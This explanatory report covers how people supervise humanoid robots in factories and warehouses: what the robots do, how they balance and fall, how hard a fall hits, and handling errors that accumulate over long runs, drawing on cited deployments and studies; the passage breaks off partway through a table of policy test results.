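# Human supervision of humanoid robots in factories and warehouses

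## What factory humanoids do and who supervises them

A humanoid robot has two arms and a human-like upper body, and moves on legs or wheels. Since 2023, a few manufacturers and logistics companies have given these robots repetitive jobs such as carrying bins of parts, lifting plastic totes onto conveyors, loading sheet metal, and sorting components. Nobody steers each movement, but people nearby watch the robot, stop it if necessary, free it when it gets stuck, and repair it. Other workers usually stay on the other side of a barrier. This supervision protects people from the robot and keeps production going when the robot fails.

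### The robots and their jobs

Manufacturers use the word "humanoid" loosely. *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026) describes Digit, a warehouse robot from the Oregon company Agility Robotics, as having birdlike legs and hands closer to claws. Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst told investors that the company never set out to build something that looks like a person. Other models have no legs. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) lists the Galbot S1, which has two arms on a wheeled base and handles heavy loads, among the year's new humanoids. Whether a robot has legs or wheels matters more for supervision than its face or fingers, because a two-legged robot must keep balancing to stay upright.

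*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports an average height of 163 centimetres and an average weight of 66 kilograms, based on data from more than 160 humanoid models. Today's Digit is close to that weight, and the next version, Digit 5, will weigh about twice as much.

Each of the humanoid deployments described here covers one task in one controlled area, as Sellers (2026) observes in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*. At the German company Schaeffler's car-parts factory in South Carolina, the robot Digit carries 25-pound (11-kilogram) baskets of parts from a stamping press to a conveyor belt. Each trip takes about a minute, and Digit works two four-hour shifts with a recharging break between them, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Schaeffler's *Welcome aboard Robo* describes the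 other end of the job, where Digit has loaded and unloaded a washing machine since early 2025. At a Georgia warehouse of the logistics company GXO, Digit lifts totes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. Robots from the Californian company Figure AI loaded sheet-metal parts for BMW.

A cycle is one complete repetition of such a job. A robot that needs a minute or two per cycle completes a few hundred in a working day, so a mistake that looks rare in a demonstration can happen every shift.

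A purpose-built machine would usually be faster and more precise than a humanoid, but a humanoid can, in principle, do many jobs in buildings laid out for people. Prather and Keller accept the principle but call the return on investment unclear. Agility puts the cost of a robot at $10 to $25 an hour, while an entry-level job at the Schaeffler plant pays $20, so whether the robot saves money depends a good deal on how much human attention it needs.

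### How the robot is controlled

To pick up a tote, Digit's software must determine where the tote is, where the robot's arms are, and which movement to make next. It uses sensor readings that can come from depth cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), an inertial unit that measures tilt and acceleration, and encoders that measure the position and speed of each joint.

That next movement comes from a programmed routine or a learned policy. A programmed routine is a series of steps that an engineer wrote in advance, such as walking to a spot, reaching to a set height and closing the grippers. A learned policy is a neural network that turns camera images and joint readings into movements, and it is trained on demonstrations or by trial and error. To make the demonstrations, a person performs the task repeatedly through teleoperation, which means controlling the robot directly,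 often from a distance. Training adjusts the network until its output resembles the demonstrated movements, and further practice, much of it in simulation, refines the result.

Real systems combine conventional control with learned policies. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* describes using both, with the policies trained from teleoperated demonstrations. The company's engineers still set up each task as a structured workflow, with a pickup location, a drop-off location and a type of object. Learning mainly saves engineering time. Agility's co-founder Shelton (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee that a skilled engineer used to need many months to develop one new application.

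A much faster controller runs beneath the task software. Many times a second, it converts the intended movement into motor commands, reads the joint sensors and corrects any error. On a legged robot, it also handles balance. A full tote shifts the robot's weight forward, so the legs have to compensate before the robot tips over.

Fleet-management software sits above both, assigning work to robots, showing their state and raising alarms. Agility's version, Arc, holds the site map and workflow definition, coordinates the handover of totes between mobile robots, Digit and the conveyors, and gives staff a place to troubleshoot, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

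*ROSA* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA and Stanford University, describes a fuller version of this arrangement. In its "robot factory", fleets of general-purpose robots do known production tasks while human operators handle exceptions. An action model produces the movements, taking tens to hundreds of milliseconds per computation. A slower planning model, which may need several seconds, breaks a long job into steps. A third model checks camera images for danger, perhaps once a second, and a fourth checks whether the task is succeeding.

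The last of these is needed because action models typically generate movements without checking that the job got done, so a robot that has missed its part may carry on as though it were holding one. When ROSA detects a failure, it can try again or revise the plan, and after repeated failures it calls a person. The large models can run on shared servers, but low-level control and emergency stopping stay on the robot so that a network fault cannot disable them. Jiang and colleagues tested the system on one real robot arm and up to 64 virtual robots, so their paper is better read as a design for humanoid fleets than as a description of a working one.

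### The older arrangement: an arm behind a fence

Most industrial robots are much simpler than humanoids. A fixed arm repeats a programmed path even if something is in the way, so the standard protection is a fence that cuts the power when opened. An arm stops when it loses power, but a legged humanoid may fall over, which is one reason this method does not work as well for humanoids.

Fixed robot arms have always needed human attention too, and early accidents show some of the reasons. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts three deaths. In 1979 Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand because the automated inventory system had a fault, and a transfer vehicle's arm crushed him. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, jumped over the safety fence to fix an arm and accidentally set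 it moving. In 1984 an American operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor.

The three had gone in to fetch, mend and clean so that production could continue, not to watch the robot for danger. Much of the supervision of humanoids consists of similar tasks.

### The people on a shift

In this report, a supervisor is anyone whose job includes watching robots and acting when they fail. Several kinds of workers do this for at least part of the day, and one person at a small site may fill more than one role.

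Line workers do the jobs before and after the robot's, filling the baskets it collects or using the parts it delivers, so they are often well placed to see when something has gone wrong. Some line workers become supervisors. At Schaeffler, the person who used to carry the baskets was promoted to a supervisory post.

A floor attendant stands near the robot and watches it. Futurism's *Call The Sitter* reports that at the Schaeffler plant, an "Agility contractor" watches Digit through a plexiglass enclosure. The attendant's usual work is intervention, which means pausing, resetting, correcting or recovering the robot when work can't go on otherwise. An attendant who watches one robot all day costs about as much as the worker whose task the robot took over, so the role makes economic sense mainly as a temporary one, or once each attendant looks after several robots.

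A remote operator does similar work from a screen. The operator sees alarms and camera images, can restart a task or change an instruction, and on some systems can teleoperate the robot. Jiang and colleagues describe operators in Amazon's warehouses who step in when a robot fails to complete an action, encounters something uncertain or reaches a safety-critical state. Most of Amazon's robots are not humanoids, but humanoid makers intend the same division of labour.

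Maintenance technicians service the robot's batteries, joints, grippers and sensors. They often work for the manufacturer or under contract to it. Crowe (2026) gives the planned terms for Digit 5 in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. Renting would cost about $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance. A customer could instead buy the robot for about $200,000 and pay roughly $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, which over five years would add up to nearly the purchase price.

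The manufacturer's engineers do most of their work before the robot's first shift, when they map the site and configure the task. They return, in person or remotely, when the job changes or a fault keeps recurring. They also use data from deployed robots, which can include failures, to train new skills.

### Protecting people and keeping the work going

Supervision of factory humanoids has two distinct purposes, keeping production running and keeping people safe. If Digit drops a basket inside its enclosure, nobody is in danger, but the conveyor runs empty until someone picks the basket up. A worker who steps into Digit's path is a safety problem even when the robot is carrying its baskets perfectly, and it must stop or keep clear at once.

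A person watching a screen cannot react fast enough, or pay attention steadily enough, to be the main protection against a moving machine. That protection has to come from barriers, sensors and stop functions that work whether or not anyone is watching. Recovering a dropped basket can wait a minute, and it needs a person's judgement and hands. Agility makes the same distinction in its design for Digit 5, where Arc coordinates the work and an independent safety controller on the robot can intervene without a cloud connection. The danger-checking model in the ROSA design also supplements the onboard safety mechanisms, and its one check a second would probably be too slow to replace them.

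Supervision that protects people does not necessarily keep the work going, and the reverse is also true. The Digit at Schaeffler works behind plexiglass because it cannot detect people nearby. Better sensors may eventually make the plexiglass unnecessary, but they will not deal with a basket the robot has failed to move. The two purposes can also conflict, because every protective stop interrupts work that someone must then restart, and every recovery by hand brings a person within reach of the robot.

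### How many there are

Robot makers are now shipping tens of thousands of humanoids, but estimates vary widely. The market-research firm IDC counted close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, while Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports a count of 19,100 by Smart Analytics Global. A Chinese industry committee claimed more than 40,000 from China alone, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

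| Count | Shipped, January–June 2026 | Where the robots went |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, in Sellers | close to 25,000 | about 30% to real-world work of all kinds |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | 13% to manufacturing, 5% to warehousing and logistics |
| Smart Analytics Global, in TechRepublic | about 19,100 | over 70% to "industrial and commercial" uses |
| Chinese industry committee, in Tao and Zhang | over 40,000, from China alone | — |

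The three research firms disagree about the figures for individual companies as well as which companies to include. Their figures for Unitree, one of the two largest makers, range from roughly 5,000 to more than 7,000.

Counterpoint's breakdown of shipments by use is the most helpful because it separates factories and warehouses from everything else. Together they received 18% of shipments, or about 4,000 robots in six months. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, and about 19% to service and guidance. IDC's figure is fairly consistent with this, since its "real-world work" category includes shops and tourism as well as industry. The 70% from Smart Analytics Global is not consistent with it, and the term "commercial" is probably too vague to show much about production lines.

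The industrial share of humanoid shipments is rising, but factories do not drive the market. IDC put real-world work at only about 16% of shipments in 2025. In its latest count, which the Chinese financial site Eastmoney reported in *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and over 38,000 in nine months. It attributed most of the growth to robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places.

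A robot shipped to a factory may spend months on trial or gathering training data instead of doing production work. Early in 2026 a McKinsey consultant told the Wall Street Journal that around 200 humanoids were working in factories worldwide. That was one person's estimate and the number has surely grown, but it is far below the shipment figures. The research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in production in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028. Agility, whose robots have been in commercial use for nearly three years, reports 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites, about what 32 full-time employees work in a year.

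## How a humanoid loses its balance

A two-legged humanoid has actively controlled stability, which means it stays up only through powered corrections and may fall if they stop or go wrong. The time this leaves a supervisor to respond depends mostly on physics, and a simple model gives a good estimate.

### The robot as an upside-down pendulum

Engineers often picture a standing robot as one heavy point on top of a weightless leg. The point is the centre of mass, the average position of all the robot's weight, usually near the hips. The area of support is the soles of the feet and, when both feet are down, the floor between them. A motionless robot stays up only while its centre of mass is above that area.

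Unlike a hanging pendulum, which swings back when pushed, an inverted pendulum keeps going, because gravity pulls it further towards the side it already leans to, and this effect strengthens as the lean grows. The centre of mass accelerates sideways at (g/h)·x, where x is its horizontal distance from the point of support, h is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). The lean therefore grows exponentially, with a time constant of √(h/g). Once the fall is well under way, the lean multiplies by about 2.7 in each interval of that length.

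For a robot whose centre of mass is at 0.9 metres, the time constant is √(0.9/9.81), or about 0.3 seconds. Suppose the robot is at rest, 2 degrees out of balance, and stops correcting. After t seconds its lean is 2° × cosh(t/0.303), where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, which starts out flat and soon grows almost exponentially. The lean reaches about 5 degrees after half a second, 12 degrees after three quarters of a second and 27 degrees after one second, and passes 30 degrees almost immediately afterwards.

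This figure is rough because a real robot's weight is spread along its body, and a stiff rod with the same centre of mass would take about 1.2 seconds. The model also assumes that the hips stay at one height, which is not true on a slope. In *Toward Robust, Contact-Aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, Gu (2026) tested research controllers on Agility's Digit and found that one built on a version of the pendulum model struggled even on mildly difficult ground, while a learned policy trained partly to imitate it coped. The model's assumptions hold much better on a flat factory floor.

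### Where the next step must land

A robot can correct a small lean by pressing harder with its toes or heels, or by swinging its arms. A larger one requires a step, and the pendulum model shows where that step has to go. If the centre of mass is at x and moving at speed v, the foot must land at

x + v·√(h/g).

This place is the capture point, which Pratt and colleagues described in a 2006 paper on recovering from pushes. If the foot lands exactly there, the centre of mass comes to rest above it. If the foot lands short, the gap between the foot and the capture point grows exponentially, with the same time constant as before, and the robot needs another, longer step.

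Suppose the same robot is standing with its centre of mass directly over one foot when a bump sets it moving at 0.5 metres per second. The capture point is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 metres away, so a short step is enough. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to put its foot down, the distance grows to about 0.4 metres. After 0.6 seconds it is 1.1 metres, further than a robot of this size can comfortably step. A robot that reacts late may therefore fall after a bump that it could easily have handled by stepping sooner.

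A robot's ability to recover also depends on the direction of the push. Gu worked out the largest push that Cassie, an earlier two-legged robot from Agility, could recover from within two steps, for 12 directions and several moments in the stride. A push towards the free leg requires a wide step, while a push towards the standing leg forces the free leg to cross over, and the legs may collide. Gu's planner recalculated the steps 50 times a second, and a lower-level controller adjusted the robot's movements 2,000 times a second to follow them.

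### What a supervisor can do in one second

Most supervisors will be looking at something else when a robot stumbles. Even someone who is watching it and expecting trouble might take a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal. It takes longer to recognise that a stumble has become a fall, and longer still to reach a button.

Measured falls are about as fast as the model predicts. *ReLoco* (2026) describes a controller for Tiangong 3.0, a humanoid 1.70 metres tall that weighs 64.5 kilograms. In 30 trials, researchers kicked the robot over, and it reached the ground in 0.96 seconds on average. Falls onto the back took 1.38 seconds, and falls to the side took 0.71. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) timed a typical sequence in videos of robots at work. The foot slips slightly, the torso jerks and the centre of mass shifts sideways, all in about 1.2 seconds.

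Even a supervisor who reacted instantly could do little, because there is no good control to press. An emergency stop that cuts power also ends the balance corrections, and a controlled stop takes time and requires a robot that can still balance. A person watching therefore can't prevent a fall, but people can prepare for one by keeping the floor clean and everyone out of the robot's reach, and can deal with the robot and its load afterwards.

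### The energy of a fall

The average humanoid in the study that Prather and Keller wrote for a group at the engineering association IEEE weighs 66 kilograms and is 163 centimetres tall. If its centre of mass is at 55% of its height, roughly as in a person, it is 0.9 metres above the floor. Falling flat lowers it by about 0.8 metres and releases about 520 joules (66 × 9.81 × 0.8), the same energy as a 25-kilogram sack of cement dropped from just over 2 metres. If the body stays stiff as it topples, the head hits the floor at nearly 7 metres per second (25 km/h).

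An 11-kilogram basket held at chest height would add about 100 joules. A robot of the same height but twice the weight, roughly what Agility plans for Digit 5, would double the figure.

That is enough energy to hurt someone badly, but the injury also depends on the hardness of the surface, the area of contact, the part of the body hit, and whether the person is free to move or pinned against the floor. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped a 5-kilogram weight from 1 metre, which gives it less than a tenth of the energy of a falling humanoid. The peak force was 86.8 kilonewtons without padding and 11.2 kilonewtons with 12 millimetres of a material that stiffens on impact. They also pushed over a 42-kilogram humanoid and found that padding reduced the peak pressure under its torso from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals. These results show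 that padding helps, but they come from tests on a floor and a punching bag, so they are little evidence of how well it would protect a person's ribs or skull.

Research on people hit by robots mostly concerns robots other than humanoids. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes experiments with volunteers, crash-test dummies and cadavers, with the cadavers mostly of older adults. Dummy tests with service robots and personal mobility devices predicted severe head injuries when the person fell to the ground after the first impact. Prather and Keller point out that existing contact limits for collaborative robots were derived for single arms on fixed or stable bases, and that nobody yet knows what limits would suit a humanoid. They also warn that a collapsing robot could trap anyone underneath it.

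Wen's study covers 126 hazardous events drawn from research papers, industrial demonstration reports and online videos. The largest category, with 18 events, was a robot falling onto a person. These counts give only a rough idea of how falls compare with other dangers, because a dramatic fall is more likely than a pinched finger to end up in a video. They also can't be used to calculate accident rates, because the collection doesn't include the hours that passed without incident.

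### What starts a fall

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws on experiments with real robots to identify six causes of falls: slips, trips, outside forces, sensor errors, delays, and differences between the real robot and the one its controller was designed or trained for. These causes usually combine. For instance, a foot may slip while the controller is already working with late information.

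In a slip, the support moves out from under the centre of mass. In a trip, the swinging foot stops before it reaches the capture point. Gu names occasional tripping as one of the main failures in hardware trials with another humanoid, the Booster T1. In 20 attempts at each task, the robot picked up a box 70% of the time, carried one to another table 50% of the time and opened a door 75% of the time.

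A push gives the centre of mass a speed that the robot didn't plan for. In a workcell without people, the push most likely comes from the robot's own task, such as when a tote catches on the edge of a conveyor.

Carrying a load moves a robot's centre of mass. If a 66-kilogram robot holds an 11-kilogram basket 40 centimetres in front of its body, the combined centre of mass moves forward by almost 6 centimetres, a large part of the distance between the ankle and the toes. The robot can lean back to compensate, but if the basket then slips from its grippers, the load no longer offsets the lean. Parts sliding around inside a basket also shift the centre of mass, but by less.

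Sensor errors make the robot balance around the wrong position. If the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres high, an error of 2 degrees in the measured tilt makes the controller misplace it by about 3 centimetres.

Motors can fail or overheat. Limiting the current is the usual protection against overheating, but it may leave a knee motor too weak to catch the robot at the end of a step. Wen lists motors at their torque limit as one warning sign of control and power faults, which made up 7 of the 126 events. Gu, who has worked with five humanoid models, including Digit and Figure 02, calls hardware reliability a persistent bottleneck and wants robots that keep a stable temperature and survive falls.

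The danger of a communication fault depends on where it happens. A robot that loses contact with its fleet-management software can still balance if its balance controller runs on board. A delay between its own sensors, computer and motors is much more dangerous. Meng and colleagues simulated delays of up to 0.2 seconds, long enough for the distance from the foot to the capture point to nearly double.

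Software can crash, but a balance controller can also fail while running exactly as its programmers intended. Prather and Keller note that a robot's stability depends heavily on its control algorithm, and that nobody can test every combination of task, surroundings and disturbance. The problem is worse for learned policies, because their behaviour in an unfamiliar situation is hard to predict.

Wen's data suggest that physical causes are much more common than system faults. Balance problems accounted for 29% of the warning signs and grip problems for 23%, compared with 6% for system faults such as communication delays. The share of system faults is probably too low, though, because a slipping foot is easier to see on video than a late data packet. In about 73% of events, two or more warning signs overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

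### Why stopping the motors is not enough

Brakes that lock the joints when the power goes off don't make a humanoid safe. Prather and Keller argue that even with every joint locked, one has to assume the pose is unstable.

A robot that freezes in the middle of a step may topple because its centre of mass is outside its area of support. If it freezes with both feet down, it may well stay up, but a small lean or push can still topple it. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres high and 10 centimetres behind the front edge of its feet, it tips over once it leans forward more than about 6 degrees. A steady forward push of about 70 newtons at hip height, roughly the force needed to lift a 7-kilogram weight, is enough to tip the average 66-kilogram robot. A robot with unpowered joints and no brakes is even less likely to stay up, because its knees fold.

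Safety standards commonly require that a stop not create new hazards. A walking humanoid may have to take another step, bend its knees or throw out an arm before it can come to rest, and it could hit someone with any of those movements. Prather and Keller conclude that designers can reduce the danger of instability in such robots but can't remove it.

Prather and Keller also prefer to express stability as a rate of success at particular behaviours in particular conditions. Machine-safety standards instead grade a protective function by its hourly rate of dangerous failures. Important functions on industrial robots typically need performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That measure suits random faults, such as a relay that sticks, but a robot can fall with every part in working order if the floor is oily or a load is heavier than expected. Prather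 and Keller compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, for which a separate standard covers hazards that arise without any malfunction.

Suppose a robot takes 2,000 steps an hour and falls on one step in a million, or once every 500 hours on average. If someone spills oil in its path, the chance of falling on each step might rise a thousandfold. The robot would then fall once every half hour on average, even though its components are as reliable as before.

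This seems right, but hourly rates can still be useful. A site where the robot does a single job could count falls per hour and get a meaningful figure for that job, but it couldn't assume the figure would hold if the floor, load or route changed.

The study's most practical suggestion for now is to leave room for the robot to fall. Prather and Keller give the example of a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, extended in the direction it is moving. If a person enters the zone, the robot stands still with both feet on the ground, ideally in a pose from which it would fall away from the person. Prather and Keller also mention soft contact points, airbags and overhead gantries.

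### Predicting a fall and softening it

Later research suggests a possible response to the IEEE study's first argument. If a robot can detect that it is about to fall, and fall gently, lying on the floor might count as a reasonably safe state. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, lists fault-tolerant control for falls and hardware failures among recent trends in the field.

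Algorithms can predict falls quite well. *Standing Tall* (2025) reports one for full-sized two-legged robots that gave no false alarms and estimated the time left before the fall, although its tests with pushes from all directions used a standing robot, not one carrying a load. Meng and colleagues trained a small neural network on the robot's tilt, rotation and joint readings. It recognised an unavoidable fall 0.41 seconds before impact on average and misclassified 0.06% of stable moments as falls. A version that gave 0.70 seconds of warning had a higher false alarm rate of 0.16%.

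The network checks the robot 50 times a second, or 180,000 times an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.06% would mean more than 100 false alarms an hour, and each could make a stable robot throw itself to the floor. The rate in ordinary work should be much lower, because the test data came from robots that were already in trouble, and the network raised no false alarms when the researchers pushed a real robot. But a factory would want to see the rate over many hours of normal walking before switching such a system on.

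Once the network detects a fall, a second learned policy takes over. It lowers the pelvis, turns the body and uses the arms and torso to protect the head and hands. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, this reduced the peak contact force by 68% compared with a robot that kept trying to walk. The test on a real robot used a different measure and a tougher comparison. Peak impulse was 22% lower than when the robot's joints went soft and only resisted movement. The robot was a Unitree G1, which is only about 1.3 metres tall, and the method works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground.

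The larger difficulty is that this work aims to protect the robot. Meng and colleagues penalise impacts according to the cost and importance of the part hit, and their calculation does not account for people nearby. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures the kinetic energy of each body part, which would matter to a bystander, but uses it to estimate damage to the robot. A robot that twists and throws out an arm to save its cameras may sweep through more space than one that drops. The same methods could probably teach a robot to fall away from people if it knows where they are.

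They all need working motors as well. A robot may be able to stay upright through a brief interruption. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), one kept its balance after its motors produced no torque for half a second. If the power doesn't come back, no control policy can help, but padding and an empty floor still do. Prather and Keller's argument therefore stands on the narrow question of whether an unpowered humanoid is safe.

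### Getting up again

Robots have become good at getting up. In the *ReLoco* trials, the researchers kicked Tiangong 3.0 a total of 68 times, with these results:

| Result of the kick | While standing | While walking | While running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed up | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Fell and got up unaided | 34 | 1 | 3 |
| Hardware protection stopped it | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| All kicks | 47 | 10 | 11 |

The robot got up after all 38 falls in which its controller stayed active, taking an average of 2.64 seconds in the 30 falls that the researchers timed. The other nine kicks, or 13%, triggered the hardware's own protection and ended the trial, so a person presumably had to step in. The columns aren't comparable because nobody measured how hard the kicks were.

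These figures describe what happens after a deliberate kick, not how often a robot falls at work. The closest evidence *ReLoco* gives for a fall rate is about 10 minutes of outdoor walking without a fall. That result is encouraging, but the test was so short that the true rate could be as high as about 18 falls an hour (at 95% confidence). Measuring a useful rate for a factory job would take hundreds or thousands of hours on that job.

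Obstacles make it harder for a fallen humanoid to get up. *ROOF* (2026) tested a Unitree G1 on open ground and beneath boards, boxes, a table and other obstacles. The robot stood up in every attempt on open ground but in only 95 of 150 attempts under obstacles. It could push a board aside or roll out from under a table, but it usually failed when an object such as a ladder caught one of its limbs. A fall between a rack and a conveyor, with a spilled basket around the robot's legs, is probably more like the obstacle tests than the open-ground ones.

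The robot must also survive the fall. Wang and colleagues found that without padding, their humanoid broke after one or two dynamic falls, with cracked housings, damaged circuit boards and jammed motors. With padding, it went through more than 30 falls and recoveries without visible damage. Several members of the team work for the robot's manufacturer, and the team hasn't yet tested how well the padding ages. Still, the difference is large, and padding is fairly cheap.

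A robot that gets up by itself spares its supervisor from lifting 66 kilograms, but the supervisor may still have to intervene. The basket is still on the floor, and someone should check the robot for damage before it picks up another one. Getting up unaided is also a hazard if a person has already come over to help. Wen's collection includes six accidents around stopping and restarting, and unexpected restarts are a typical trigger of startled reactions. In a factory, it may be better for a fallen robot to stay down until someone tells it to get up.

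### Legs and wheels

Most of these problems disappear if the robot has a wide, heavy base with at least three wheels. Such a base is statically stable, so it stays upright without power. If the robot's centre of mass is 0.6 metres high and 0.3 metres inside the edge of the base, it has to tilt about 27 degrees before it tips over, compared with 6 degrees for the frozen humanoid above. Someone can cut its power at almost any moment and it will stay where it is, although its arms may still sag or drop something.

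Wheeled robots can tip over too, especially if they hold a heavy load far out or high up, brake hard or drive off an edge. Existing standards for mobile robots and industrial trucks cover some of these familiar risks, and engineers can calculate safe limits for load, reach and speed in advance.

Some wheeled robots also have to balance actively. Robots with two wheels side by side, like a Segway, obey the same pendulum equation as a walking robot and have to keep driving their wheels back under the centre of mass, so they fall when the power fails. Prather and Keller therefore put them in the same class as legged robots, and the planned safety standard ISO 25785-1 covers both.

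Legged robots can climb stairs, step over obstacles and fit into narrow spaces, and by stepping they can recover from pushes that would tip a rigid structure with the same small footprint. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that problems with two-legged robots must still be solved before people can safely be near them as they walk. He expects the humanoids of fifteen years from now to look like neither today's models nor human beings. In a factory with a level floor and no stairs on the route, a stable wheeled base has few disadvantages compared with legs, and a supervisor can switch off a jammed robot without first working out which way it will fall.

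## Mishandled objects, worn parts and changing conditions

A robot on a wide wheeled base rarely falls over, but it can still drop a part, pick up two at once or put one down in the wrong place. These handling errors are harder to count than falls because some go unnoticed until somebody inspects the product. They can also become more common over time. A robot that handled every part correctly in its acceptance test may do worse six months later, when its grippers have worn and a supplier has changed the packaging.

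### What goes wrong at each step

Most jobs that factories give humanoids are forms of pick-and-place. The robot locates an object, reaches for it, grasps it, carries it, places it and lets go.

A robot can choose the wrong object or misjudge where the right one is. Transparent, shiny and thin objects are particularly hard to locate. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes two robot arms (not a humanoid) that insert and solder cables at a motor factory of the Korean company Neuromeka. Depth readings there were too noisy to locate cable tips and holes precisely, so the team relied on ordinary colour images. A robot's own hands can also block its view when accuracy matters most. In Gu's trials with the Booster T1, the measured position of a box or door handle became less accurate when something hid the object during the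 grasp.

While reaching, the arm can hit a rack, nudge a neighbouring object or stop in slightly the wrong place. If the robot walks to its work, standing in the wrong place can cause the same problems. In *Humanoid Hanoi* (2026), a humanoid moved boxes between stacks, and one grasp failed because the robot's estimate of its position was far off to one side.

A gripper can miss an object, hold it too loosely or crush it. *Stow* (2025) describes an Amazon robot that packs goods into the fabric bins of mobile shelves and also isn't a humanoid. Its gripper squeezes every item with 80 newtons of force, which can damage lightweight boxes. Grippers also pick up two parts at once, especially when the parts' edges are hard to see.

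An object can slip, swing or catch on something while the robot carries it. Placing it usually takes more precision than carrying it. Figure's robots at BMW had to position sheet metal to within 5 millimetres, and the cables at Neuromeka had only 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres of clearance in their holes. A part that misses may lie crooked or jam halfway in. Even a well-placed part can stick to the gripper or tip over on release. In one *Humanoid Hanoi* trial, the robot kicked the box while putting it down or standing up again.

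### Which errors need a person

A robot can often retry if the object is still within reach and in view. *PEAfowl* (2026), which tests a learned policy for two-armed robots, gives the example of a missed grasp. The policy works from current camera images, so it may try again even without software for detecting failures. Neuromeka's arms retry by design. When a force sensor under the motor detects a stuck cable, the arm pulls back a few millimetres and tries again. Amazon's stowing robot keeps hold of an item that doesn't fit and returns it to the queue, which wastes one cycle of roughly 11 to 14 seconds.

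Some policies recover less well. Gu found that a humanoid often got stuck after making an error. Once further training had improved its policy, it took small steps closer when it missed a door handle and tried again.

A person has to intervene when the object is on the floor, wedged or out of sight. One error can also hold up every later step. In *Recova* (2026), automatic recovery helped most in tasks such as ring stacking, where a single misplaced ring blocks the remaining steps. A part that sits crooked in a welding fixture holds up a production line in the same way. A robot that keeps retrying may bend a jammed part by pulling on it, so it makes sense to limit the number of attempts.

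Unnoticed errors can be the most expensive. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) examines programs that control robots in tasks such as hanging up tools and packing syringes. Misplaced objects accounted for 49% of failures, and in 93% of those cases the program finished without reporting an error.

In both failed operations in Neuromeka's factory run, the cable caught on the edge of its hole, bent and suddenly snapped in. While still shaking, it passed briefly through the correct position, so the software registered a success and stopped pushing. The cable then settled only partly inserted and came loose in later handling. A worker found both faults during routine inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds, but they would have cost far more to fix after the motors had left the factory.

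*Stow* reports on 100,000 attempts to stow items in a working warehouse, and the people who reviewed them recorded even problems that hadn't yet caused trouble. Some items hung out of their bins, and some of the elastic bands that hold goods in place hadn't closed properly. Items left this way may fall out later when a mobile robot moves the shelves, and by then it is hard to tell which machine or person was responsible.

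### Why repetition exposes errors

A robot that completes 400 cycles a day will make a one-in-500 error on more than half of its working days. Production also brings many problems that nobody thought to include in the acceptance test, such as a dented tote, a torn label or two parts stuck together with oil, though each may be rare.

Errors can also build up from one cycle to the next. Suppose a robot stacks trays, lining up each one with the tray below, and always places them 2 millimetres too far left. The tenth tray is then 20 millimetres out of line. If the direction of the error were random, the errors would partly cancel, and the tenth tray would typically be about 6 millimetres out (2 × √10).

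More generally, if e is the new error in each cycle and a is the share of the old error that remains, the error after the next cycle is

xₙ₊₁ = a·xₙ + e.

When a is 1, as with the trays, a constant error accumulates. If the robot corrects half of the old error each time, a is 0.5 and the total levels off at e/(1 − a), or 4 millimetres. If it measures every position from a fixed mark, a is zero and the error stays at 2 millimetres however long the robot works. Guides, locating pins and fixtures prevent the build-up mechanically, which is one reason factories use so many of them.

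Every pick from a bin of loose parts disturbs the pile, and nothing resets it before the next pick. The easy parts tend to go first, leaving the ones that are tangled or pressed against a wall of the bin.

Another weakness of learned policies is that they are trained on few examples of scenes disturbed by the previous cycle, because demonstrations normally start from a tidy scene and end as soon as the task succeeds. *Habilis-β* (2026), by Tommoro Robotics, reports that policies with high success rates in single trials deteriorated rapidly when they had to repeat the task.

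### Long runs of learned policies

Tommoro's researchers tested this on the RB-Y1, a two-armed humanoid made by Rainbow Robotics. In each cycle, the robot took one object from each of two bins and dropped both into a box moving along a conveyor. Each policy ran for an hour. Staff reset the robot whenever it ran out of time or an operator aborted the attempt, and each reset counted as an intervention. The table compares Tommoro's policy with two publicly available ones, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5.

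| Policy | Training data | Cycles completed | Interventions | Mean time between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | separate demonstrations | 19 | 78 | 46 seconds |
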